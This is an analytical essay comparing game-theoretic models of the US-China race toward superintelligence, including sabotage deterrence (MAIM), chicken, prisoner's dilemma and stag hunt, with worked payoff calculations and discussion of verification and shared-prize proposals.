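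Sabotage of an AI project does not reliably meet any of the conditions that make nuclear retaliation dependable. Wildeford and Delaney list these conditions in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The victim of a nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. Enough of its own weapons will survive to hit back, and they will almost certainly get through.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject this test, arguing that a state that strikes first does not need an arsenal that can survive an attack, and that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible. They prefer to compare the situation to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison is not very reassuring for the United States and China, because Iran, unlike either of them, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

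Waiting is also riskier than it is under MAD. A state that does nothing about a rival's AI may later be unable to act. This is the usual motive for preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

### When the threat creates a game of chicken

A driver in chicken cannot stop the other car, but a state that can wreck its rival's data centres does not need the rival to back down. If sabotage is cheap, secret and unlikely to start a war, each side may sabotage the other whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a model of this kind, in which the United States and China would both gain most from cooperation but end up sabotaging each other.

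Chicken describes the contest better when sabotage could start a war. The frontrunner yields by holding back from building superintelligence, and the laggard yields by letting the frontrunner go ahead. Each wants the other to yield, but the game is chicken only if both fear war more than yielding.

| Frontrunner's worst outcome | Laggard's worst outcome | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| War | Domination by the frontrunner | The frontrunner holds back |
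| War | War | Chicken, in which either may yield |
| Losing its lead | Domination by the frontrunner | Sabotage, and probably war |
| Losing its lead | War | The laggard lets the frontrunner go ahead |

MAIM works best in the first of these cases. As Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument, China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. In this case, only the frontrunner has the payoffs of chicken. The laggard's threat is believable because the laggard considers domination worse than war.

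Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China's leaders would rather risk nuclear war than American domination. If both sides fear war most, the frontrunner has an advantage because it moves first. Once it has visibly started recursive self-improvement, the laggard must either risk war now or accept that it might be dominated later.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence
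- a 60% chance that China, expecting this, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes. The same estimates give about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to end in war. They are one analyst's guesses, but if they are reasonable, a dangerous confrontation is about two-thirds as likely as a success.

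### Objections and replies

A laggard deciding whether to attack has to weigh how likely domination is, how well sabotage would work, and how likely sabotage is to start a war. Suppose the laggard would lose 1 from domination and 2 from war. If an attack has a 20% chance of starting a war and otherwise stops the rival for good, its expected loss is 0.4, so the laggard should attack once it thinks domination is more than 40% likely. If an attack that starts no war succeeds only half the time, the laggard should wait until it thinks domination is more than 67% likely. If the chance of war is 50%, the laggard never gains by attacking, because it expects to lose at least as much as it would from certain domination. Critics of MAIM think that states will misjudge how likely domination is, and that MAIM's supporters are too hopeful about sabotage working and not starting a war.

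Progress toward superintelligence may be hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that relied heavily on better algorithms and needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies who counted chips could miss such an advance. If China stockpiled advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, Washington could also mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence.

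Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, even without MAIM, and that inspections and checks on chip locations could improve visibility. They are right that MAIM does not create the uncertainty. But a policy of attacking on suspicion makes mistakes more harmful, and states would have the most to hide from inspectors just when inspections were needed.

Wildeford and Delaney also see no clear line that a state must not cross. The frontrunner could advance in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on its own would be a clear enough line. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by bringing down the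 American power grid. But a vague threat probably deters an attack that would cause a sudden, obvious blackout more easily than it deters a company from gradually handing over its research to AI.

Sabotage may only delay the rival, which could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argue, in a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, the frontrunner may as well continue its programme, since sabotage would leave it no worse off than yielding. The threat would then not fit Chicken, which requires the crash to be worse than yielding.

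Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself. A frontrunner that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, and one that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. A better answer is to offer the frontrunner something for stopping. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that the regime includes limits on a state's own AI as well as threats against its rivals. Delaney likewise expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also accept limits on itself. The frontrunner would then choose between sabotage and mutual restraint, which is a much easier choice than one between sabotage and defeat.

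The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. Hendrycks and Khoja do not deny the danger, but they blame it on the AI race. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and they argue that war would be less likely if states communicated clearly and increased pressure gradually than if they attacked without a plan.

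A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, found the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some reasons: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence recursion might alarm a government as much as those missiles did. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

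The beliefs that would make MAIM work are also the most likely to cause a war. According to the RAND study, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. A government has little reason to threaten sabotage if it doubts this, but a government that is certain of it also has a reason to attack, and an equally strong reason to want AGI's advantages for itself.

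Better security could make the confrontation more dangerous by removing the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain. Brinkmanship could then no longer escalate in small steps, and a laggard would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

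### Proposals and reactions in 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr sees little sign that either expects a sudden strategic defeat. By most accounts, Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the most capable model.

Several American proposals would make sabotage harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the lack of a clear American strategy against theft and sabotage of AI systems is a significant gap, and suggests that Washington commit to specific responses such as sanctions. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure, and that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,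 also want the United States to be able to withstand attack. They would neither slow the technology nor try to win the race. MAIM depends on both sides staying vulnerable, so its supporters would regard much of this hardening as a provocation.

In September, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to prepare for the possibility of striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes called this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French-language article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. In his scenario the attacker would be the United States, usually described as the frontrunner, whereas in most writing about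 MAIM the saboteur is China.

Chinese media reacted angrily to the idea of attacking Chinese data centres. 观察者网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a report on the news site Guancha, relayed the criticism that the idea was "utterly reckless" and would push technological competition toward open war. 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) highlighted Stokes's proposal that American defence and intelligence agencies work out what they would need to know before a strike. These reports are press comment, not Chinese state policy, but they give little support to Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that states will come to accept sabotage as self-defence. A state that sees a threat as plain aggression is more likely to retaliate than to hold back.

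### Whether the threat encourages yielding or haste

A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to yield, because it makes a bid for superintelligence less likely to succeed. The threat also makes speed more valuable. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before the sabotage took place could prevent it. AI Frontiers describes a further danger, in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to attack.

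Suppose that rivals have a 10% chance each month of detecting a recursion and stopping it. A careful project that takes twelve months has a 28% chance of finishing, and a hurried one that takes three months has a 73% chance. Suppose also that, compared with yielding, the frontrunner would gain as much from success as it would lose from sabotage. Then only the hurried project is worth starting. The threat deters the careful project, which is safer because it leaves more time to find out whether the AI is under control.

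Much therefore depends on how long a recursion would take. Abecassis warned that it might go from its start to superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. If it takes years, hardly anyone could finish before being sabotaged, so the threat encourages yielding, but if it takes weeks, the threat mainly encourages secrecy and speed.

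The RAND study found preventive attacks relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from gaining one. This gives a laggard another reason to hurry, because if it held back, it could become a target once the frontrunner had its monopoly. To make yielding attractive, a state that threatens sabotage would also have to convince its rival that the rival would be safe if it stopped.

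## The opposing views: no reason to yield, or no reason to race alone

In chicken, a competitor does better to yield if its rival races and to race if its rival yields. People who see competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma reject only the first claim, because they think yielding to a racing rival just lets it win. People who see a stag hunt share that objection, but they also reject the second claim because they think racing alone is a mistake.

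### One model, two games

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which covers loss of control, new weapons and war between great powers.

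Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, whichever pace the other chooses, so its average benefit is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, each country wants to accelerate even when the other does not, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, neither wants to accelerate alone. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt.

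Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Accelerating is then worth 2, and the payoffs depend on c as follows.

| Shared cost (c) | Racing alone (T) | Mutual restraint (R) | Mutual racing (P) | Yielding alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 100 | −92 | 6 | −94 | −96 | Stag hunt |

In every row, mutual racing is better than yielding alone by 2. Once one country has accelerated, both will incur c anyway, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Chicken requires yielding alone to be better than mutual racing, and no catastrophe in this model, however severe, makes it so. Abraham and colleagues call the conditions for chicken unrealistic. In their model, c would have to be negative, which means that acceleration would have to make everyone safer. But this result depends on their assumption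 that one accelerating country creates all of the danger, and they acknowledge that the game would change if a second one added to it.

Mutual restraint is possible even in the first row's prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI arrives in any given round with a fixed probability. Each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other ever does. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and both paces are equally profitable until then. A country that cheats gets its head start only if AGI arrives in that same round. Otherwise its rival catches up, and both eventually incur c. The head start is therefore worth only a tenth of 2, so mutual restraint holds if c is more than 0.2. The threat works only if the rival notices the cheating within a round. Restraint is also harder to sustain if rushing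 brings in more money along the way, as it may well do for a company that sells each new model.

Root, also writing for RAND, finds a similar pattern but starts instead from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes to the game makes the competition worse, while adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

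### How the catastrophe can drop out of the choice

On this evidence, enough fear would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. David Tan, a finance scholar, thinks fear has no such effect once a race is under way. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, models two players who are close to deploying AGI and who each expect the other to go ahead. Tan argues that the RAND model describes an earlier stage, when countries can still decide whether to start racing.

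Let d be the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe, and D the cost of that catastrophe to each player. Let V be the value of a safe AGI to whoever deploys it first, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

leading: (1 − d)V − dD − I

following: −dD

The follower gets nothing if the AGI is safe and suffers as much as the leader if it is not. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − d)V − I. The term dD appears in both lines and cancels, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice.

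Suppose that V is 10, I is 1, d is 20% and D is 100. Leading is worth −13 and following is worth −20, so a player should deploy despite the expected loss. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −193 and −200, and the advantage of leading is still 7. Tan calls the range of V in which leading is better than following but still has a negative expected payoff the "suicide region". With D at 100, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. With D at 1,000, it extends to about 251. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter players from deploying, and it widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

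In chicken, by contrast, the prospect of a worse crash makes both sides more careful. A "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that shows people how bad a larger one might be, should do the same. Tan expects a warning shot to change little unless governments respond by changing what the players stand to win or lose.

Greater fear of catastrophe could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is the safer one. Suppose a company puts the risk from its own system at 20% and the risk from its rival's at 30%. With D at 100, leading is still worth −13, but following is now worth −30. With D at 1,000, the advantage of leading grows from 17 to 107, so the company has more reason to get there first. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all presented their own companies as a safeguard against worse developers. A company that thought its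 rival was more careful would have a reason to yield, but people seldom start AI companies with that belief.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar case but adds a different argument, that states will race because they regard certain defeat as worse than a high chance of catastrophe. The cancellation in the equations above depends instead on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and just as dangerously. A player with that belief races even though losing to a safe AGI would give it zero, which is far better than catastrophe.

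### Whether waiting lowers the risk

That belief is the weak point of the argument. Tan also assumes that the risk falls as developers spend more time on safety research. But the calculation compares leading and following at the same moment, which assumes that a player cannot delay deployment at all by waiting. If waiting does cause a delay, the follower faces a smaller risk than the leader, and the two catastrophe terms no longer cancel.

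In the example, leading is worth −13 when D is 100, and waiting is better if it reduces the total risk from 20% to less than 13%. When D is 1,000, leading is worth −193, and waiting is better if it reduces the risk to less than 19.3%. As the catastrophe gets worse, a smaller reduction in risk is enough to make waiting better.

Suppose four years of safety research brought the risk down to 20%, and it keeps falling as the model assumes. With D at 100, a player should wait if its rival would then take at least 13 more months. With D at 1,000, one more month is enough. Waiting could also help if the rival might lose interest in deploying once nobody was chasing it. The chance of this would have to be at least 35% with D at 100, and at least 3.5% with D at 1,000.

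*Against racing to AGI* makes the same reply without the numbers. It leaves open what a state should do if its rival will race regardless, on the grounds that no real rival is certain to race. Racing may convince a rival that it needs to race too. Holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and the state still has time to negotiate or threaten.

Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring shows that the laggard cannot deploy for a long time, the frontrunner can ignore the competition and deploy only when the benefits justify the risk. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring might show the laggard that it is about to lose everything and prompt it to rush out an unsafe system. The cancellation is therefore most convincing for two rivals within days of deployment, and much less so for rivals with a year or more to go, who still have time to affect each other's plans.

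The payoffs give another reason to doubt that the suicide region is inescapable. If nobody deployed, each player would get zero. Deploying alone is worth −13, deploying together is worth −16.5 on average if each has an even chance of being first, and following is worth −20. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each player races only because it expects the other to, and both would stop if they could trust each other. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but inside the suicide region the payoffs already favour a mutual pause.

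### Why a state might not want to race alone

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, by accepting what advocates of racing believe. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They then argue that a state would face three dangers even if it won:

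- Its rivals might attack before it finished, as supporters of MAIM also expect.
- It might lose control of the AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it.
- The few people who controlled the AI could use it against their own country, for example in a coup. An American victory could then end the democracy that it was meant to protect.

The last two dangers would remain even if every rival had stopped, so the case against racing alone rests on them. Advocates of racing will find the argument about control hard to reject, because it relies on their own premise about how powerful the AI would be. The argument about a coup shows why a country should fear winning, but it is a weaker guide to what the country will do, because the leaders who decide might expect to be the ones in control.

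Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Companies are visibly racing, but that does not prove the prize is worth having.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong post from August 2026, turns this into a threshold. Let W be the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss from doom, and d the chance of doom if anyone builds superintelligence. Losing to a rival's controlled AI costs as much as winning gains, and if both sides race, each has an even chance of being first. The four payoffs are then

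- mutual restraint: R = 0
- racing alone: T = (1 − d)W − dD
- mutual racing: P = −dD
- yielding alone: S = −(1 − d)W − dD

Mutual restraint is stable if racing alone is worth less than zero, which happens when

d > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. It is never chicken, because in the post doom is equally likely whether one player races or both do.

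The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. That figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Most people would say extinction is far worse, but the comparison depends on who is deciding. One reader pointed out in a comment that superintelligence might let today's leaders escape death from ageing. A leader who took that hope seriously could see winning as about as good as doom is bad.

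### How much trust a pause needs

A pause can be stable but still hard to reach. Under the stag hunt rule given earlier, holding back makes sense with the payoffs above only if the probability that the rival also holds back is greater than (1 − d)W / dD. The table shows the results when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The last column also assumes that losing to the rival is as bad as doom.

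| Chance of doom | Trust needed, if losing costs W | Trust needed, if losing is as bad as doom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

At the threshold, a state would stop only if it were certain that its rival had stopped. The post is right that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, only on whether a side would want to race alone. But how bad losing would be greatly affects how much a state must trust its rival in order to stop. A government that puts the chance of doom at 20%, and fears foreign domination as much as extinction, would race if it thought the chance of being cheated was above 20%.

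Ash's better point was that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, whereas a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them. A state that trusted a cheating rival would therefore have no chance to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a close race because states could too easily break out of an agreement. Both arguments are compatible with a stag hunt but give reasons to expect it to end badly.

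Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that states need less trust to choose restraint as the gap between the payoffs of mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so monitoring can be far from perfect. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and yielding alone 0. These values assume that the column player's payoff is listed first, since the usual order would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% confident that its rival will also hold back.

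Another of their examples leads to a very different answer. American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese domination is as bad as losing control, they will build one. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. The answers differ so much because the two examples are based on opposite assumptions about how bad it is to be left behind.

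*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AGI may not bring total dominance. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, so a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would have no reason to race. With any doubt, it would still do better to race. The paper warns readers to trust the order of its numbers and not their exact size, but these two numbers are equal.

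### What the three games predict

The three games make different predictions about what competitors will do and what might stop them.

| | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a rival's announced restraint, if believed | Race | Race | Hold back |
| Effect of an irrevocable commitment to race | The rival yields | The rival races, as it would have anyway | The rival races too |
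| Effect of an irrevocable commitment to hold back | The rival races | The rival races | The rival holds back |
| Effect of a worse catastrophe | Both race less often | None, until the game itself changes | Restraint needs less trust |
| What talk can achieve | It can settle who yields, but reassurance invites racing | Little in theory | It can start mutual restraint |
| Remedy | A rule for who yields, or limits that bind both | Penalties, a shared prize, or a threat to race in later rounds | Verification |

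Chicken and the stag hunt differ most on whether a government should commit itself to building superintelligence whatever happens. Such a commitment would make its rival yield in chicken, but in a stag hunt it would remove the rival's only reason to hold back.

The predictions about talk have some experimental support. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students play all three games for small sums of money, with a new partner in every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair could first send a nonbinding message about what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what their current partner had done in the previous round. The table shows how often players cooperated.

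| Game | No information | Message | Partner's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Messages helped most in the stag hunt and hardly at all in chicken. They also helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where in theory nobody should believe a promise to cooperate. The students did not cooperate less in chicken when they could talk, unlike the language models that Cobben and colleagues tested. The experiment is weak evidence about rivals who face a catastrophe, because only one player in each pair could send a message and crashing was only slightly worse than yielding (40 points instead of 50).

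The stag hunt result may also be too encouraging. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested a conjecture by the game theorist Robert Aumann about a version of the stag hunt in which a player who plans to defect still gains if the other cooperates. Such a player would promise to cooperate either way, so Aumann conjectured that players learn nothing from an agreement to cooperate about what the other will do. In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, a defector got 55 points whatever the partner did and so had no reason to lie. AI is closer to Aumann's version. In the LessWrong model with a 20% chance of doom, a state that secretly races gets −1 if its rival pauses and −1.8 if the rival races, so it would gain by promising restraint.

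If promises prove so little, a stag hunt over AI depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman note that political scientists have found a problem with verification in other arms control, where inspections that reveal enough to catch a cheat may also reveal enough to help an enemy. They expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need huge, visible data centres and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. The second reason is weaker than the first, because the companies that seem closest to superintelligence also sell general-purpose models to the public, and an inspector might struggle to tell which product a training run was for.

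Verification alone would not stop a race that is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each side would race even if it could see that the other had stopped. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence, which citizens would rather let others pay for, so the state makes everyone pay taxes. No authority can force the United States and China to cooperate in this way. Tan proposes two substitutes. In the first, a developer would have to put down a deposit before deploying AGI and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

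The second proposal is to share the prize. This fits Jervis's older finding that states cooperate more readily when they would gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited. In the numerical example with D at 100, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 49% before the winner stopped deploying too early. Courts could enforce such a contract between companies. But a state that had gained complete military dominance could refuse to share, and its rivals would doubt a promise of peaceful use for the same reason.

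## Does one side's yielding remove the danger?

In Chicken, a driver who swerves prevents the crash, but a developer who stops is still exposed to the rival's AI. Yielding in an AI race therefore removes only the danger that a second racer adds.

The race to build the first nuclear weapon had the same feature. Some physicists on both sides feared that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction that would wipe out life on earth. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that, according to the armaments minister Albert Speer, this fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. The decision did not protect Germany from such a reaction, because the United States tested a bomb anyway. The fear turned out to be unfounded, but if it had been right, a single successful project would have killed everyone.

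Chicken fits competition over dangerous AI only if two racers are much more dangerous than one. Otherwise, a side that yields gives up the prize and gets very little safety in return.

### How much danger a second racer must add

Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1, mutual restraint 0 and a catastrophe −9. The catastrophe here is a loss of control over AI, which strikes both sides. Let p1 be its probability if one side races and p2 its probability if both do. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gain from winning and the loss from losing cancel out on average. The four payoffs are

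- racing alone: T = (1 − p1) − 9p1 = 1 − 10p1
- mutual restraint: R = 0
- yielding alone: S = −(1 − p1) − 9p1 = −1 − 8p1
- mutual racing: P = −9p2

Four pairs of risks give four different games. The figures are the author's own arithmetic, as are the other calculations from these payoffs below.

| Risk with one racer (p1) | Risk with two (p2) | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
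| 5% | 15% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.40 | −1.35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 30% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.40 | −2.70 | Chicken |
| 15% | 20% | −0.50 | 0 | −2.20 | −1.80 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | −0.50 | 0 | −2.20 | −2.70 | Both prefer to stop |

A side wants to race alone only if p1 is below 10%. It prefers yielding to joining a rival's race only if p2 is above (1 + 8p1)/9, which is about 15.6% when p1 is 5%. The game is Chicken only if both conditions hold. In the last row, each side does better by stopping, whatever the other does, so neither needs trust or an agreement to stop.

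Chicken also requires the second racer to more than double the risk. In chicken, T is greater than 0 and S is greater than P, so T + S must be greater than P. The gain from winning and the loss from losing cancel in T + S, which leaves −18p1. Since P is −9p2, p2 must be more than twice p1. This also holds if the catastrophe is worth −99 or −999, because its size is a factor on both sides of the inequality and drops out.

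The LessWrong post's model of the AI race does not produce a game of chicken because it assumes doom is equally likely whether one side races or both do. Tan relies on a similar assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* to argue that the catastrophe cancels out of the decision.

### Two systems as two separate risks

A second racer might add danger because two AI systems could go wrong instead of one. Suppose both sides finish their systems, each system independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and either catastrophe would harm everyone. Then the probability of catastrophe is p with one racer (p1) and 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², with two (p2).

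That is always slightly less than double, so chicken never arises with these payoffs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if p is below 10% and a stag hunt if p is between 10% and about 11.1%. Above about 11.1%, each side prefers to stop whatever the other does.

The result changes if losing is worth 0, so that the loser is no worse off than if nobody had raced. T is still 1 − 10p, but S becomes −9p and P becomes (1 − p)²/2 − 9(2p − p²).

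| Risk from each system | Game when losing is worth 0 |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.7% | Deadlock (both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint) |
| About 2.7% to 5.3% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 5.3% to 10% | Chicken |
| Above 10% | Both prefer to stop |

At a risk of 8%, for example, racing alone is worth 0.20, yielding alone −0.72 and mutual racing about −0.96. The game can be Chicken even if losing does some harm. As that harm shrinks, Chicken first appears when it is a little over four-fifths of the gain from winning, but only in a very narrow range of risks. If the harm is half the gain, the range runs from about 8.1% to 10%.

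Competition over AI is a game of chicken only if losing is tolerable or haste adds danger. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the existence of a second system doesn't add enough risk to make the competition chicken. The rivalry would also have to make each system more dangerous than it would have been without a rival.

### Whether rivalry makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this effect. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the "enmity" between teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to all. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins,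 and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team without rivals would choose full safety, because it would win anyway. If n teams compete and none knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where e is enmity, or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when enmity is 0.5 and 72% when enmity is 0.9. All of this danger comes from rivalry, as the chicken model requires.

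Enmity makes leaving the race less attractive. The model doesn't let teams leave, but if one of two teams could leave and did, the other would choose full safety. The team that left would then get 1 − e for certain, where e is the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.5, leaving is worth 0.5 and staying about 0.38, so each team would rather leave than race. With enmity at 0.9, leaving is worth 0.10 and staying about 0.15, so both teams would rather stay, even though the race is more dangerous.

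In Polborn's model, where the most reckless player determines how dangerous the technology becomes, a single developer would also choose a safer level than competitors do. In one example, the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. The author calculates from the example's formula that two competitors face a 7% chance of catastrophe when a stronger technology gives a moderate advantage, and 42% when it is nearly decisive. A fairly small prize can therefore create great danger if a slight edge is enough to win it.

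In Polborn's earlier model, adding competitors makes players less reckless, so two is the worst number. Safety uses up no resources in that model, and a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide the contest when there are more players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the opposite effect of adding competitors. Its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms moves resources toward speed. The disagreement matters for policy on the number of AI companies, but less for chicken, which depends on going from one racer to two.

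In the main version of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so extra labs raise the risk only by making everyone go faster. Two racing labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, and three face 75%. By Gan's formula, a lab without rivals would choose the same pace as an industry under a common rule, with a risk of about 6%. An increase from 6% to 53% is far more than chicken requires. The 75% is an illustrative figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate of the real risk. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%.

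These models all assume that moving faster reduces safety. They show how much danger rivalry could create if that is true, but they don't provide evidence for the assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage developers to be more careful. A company whose customers want dependable AI may gain from testing it more thoroughly.

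The main reason to think haste is dangerous is that safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* gives a simple version of the argument, in which doubling the speed of AI development halves the time researchers have to study and use the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Advocates of speed reply that safety research needs advanced systems to work on, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. That is a good reason to build the systems researchers need, but not to replace them as quickly as possible. Their reply also doesn't apply to problems such as agreeing on laws or reducing the risk of war, which depend on slower human institutions.

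In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But going slower also means spending more months with systems that are already dangerous. If safety researchers learned nothing during those months, the slower pace would increase the total risk. The claim that haste adds danger therefore depends on developers using the extra time well.

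Military AI could have a similar problem. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect the greatest danger just after AI gives armed forces a new ability, such as tracking targets, because mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely then. A state that fears its rival may deploy the technology before this "break-in period" ends.

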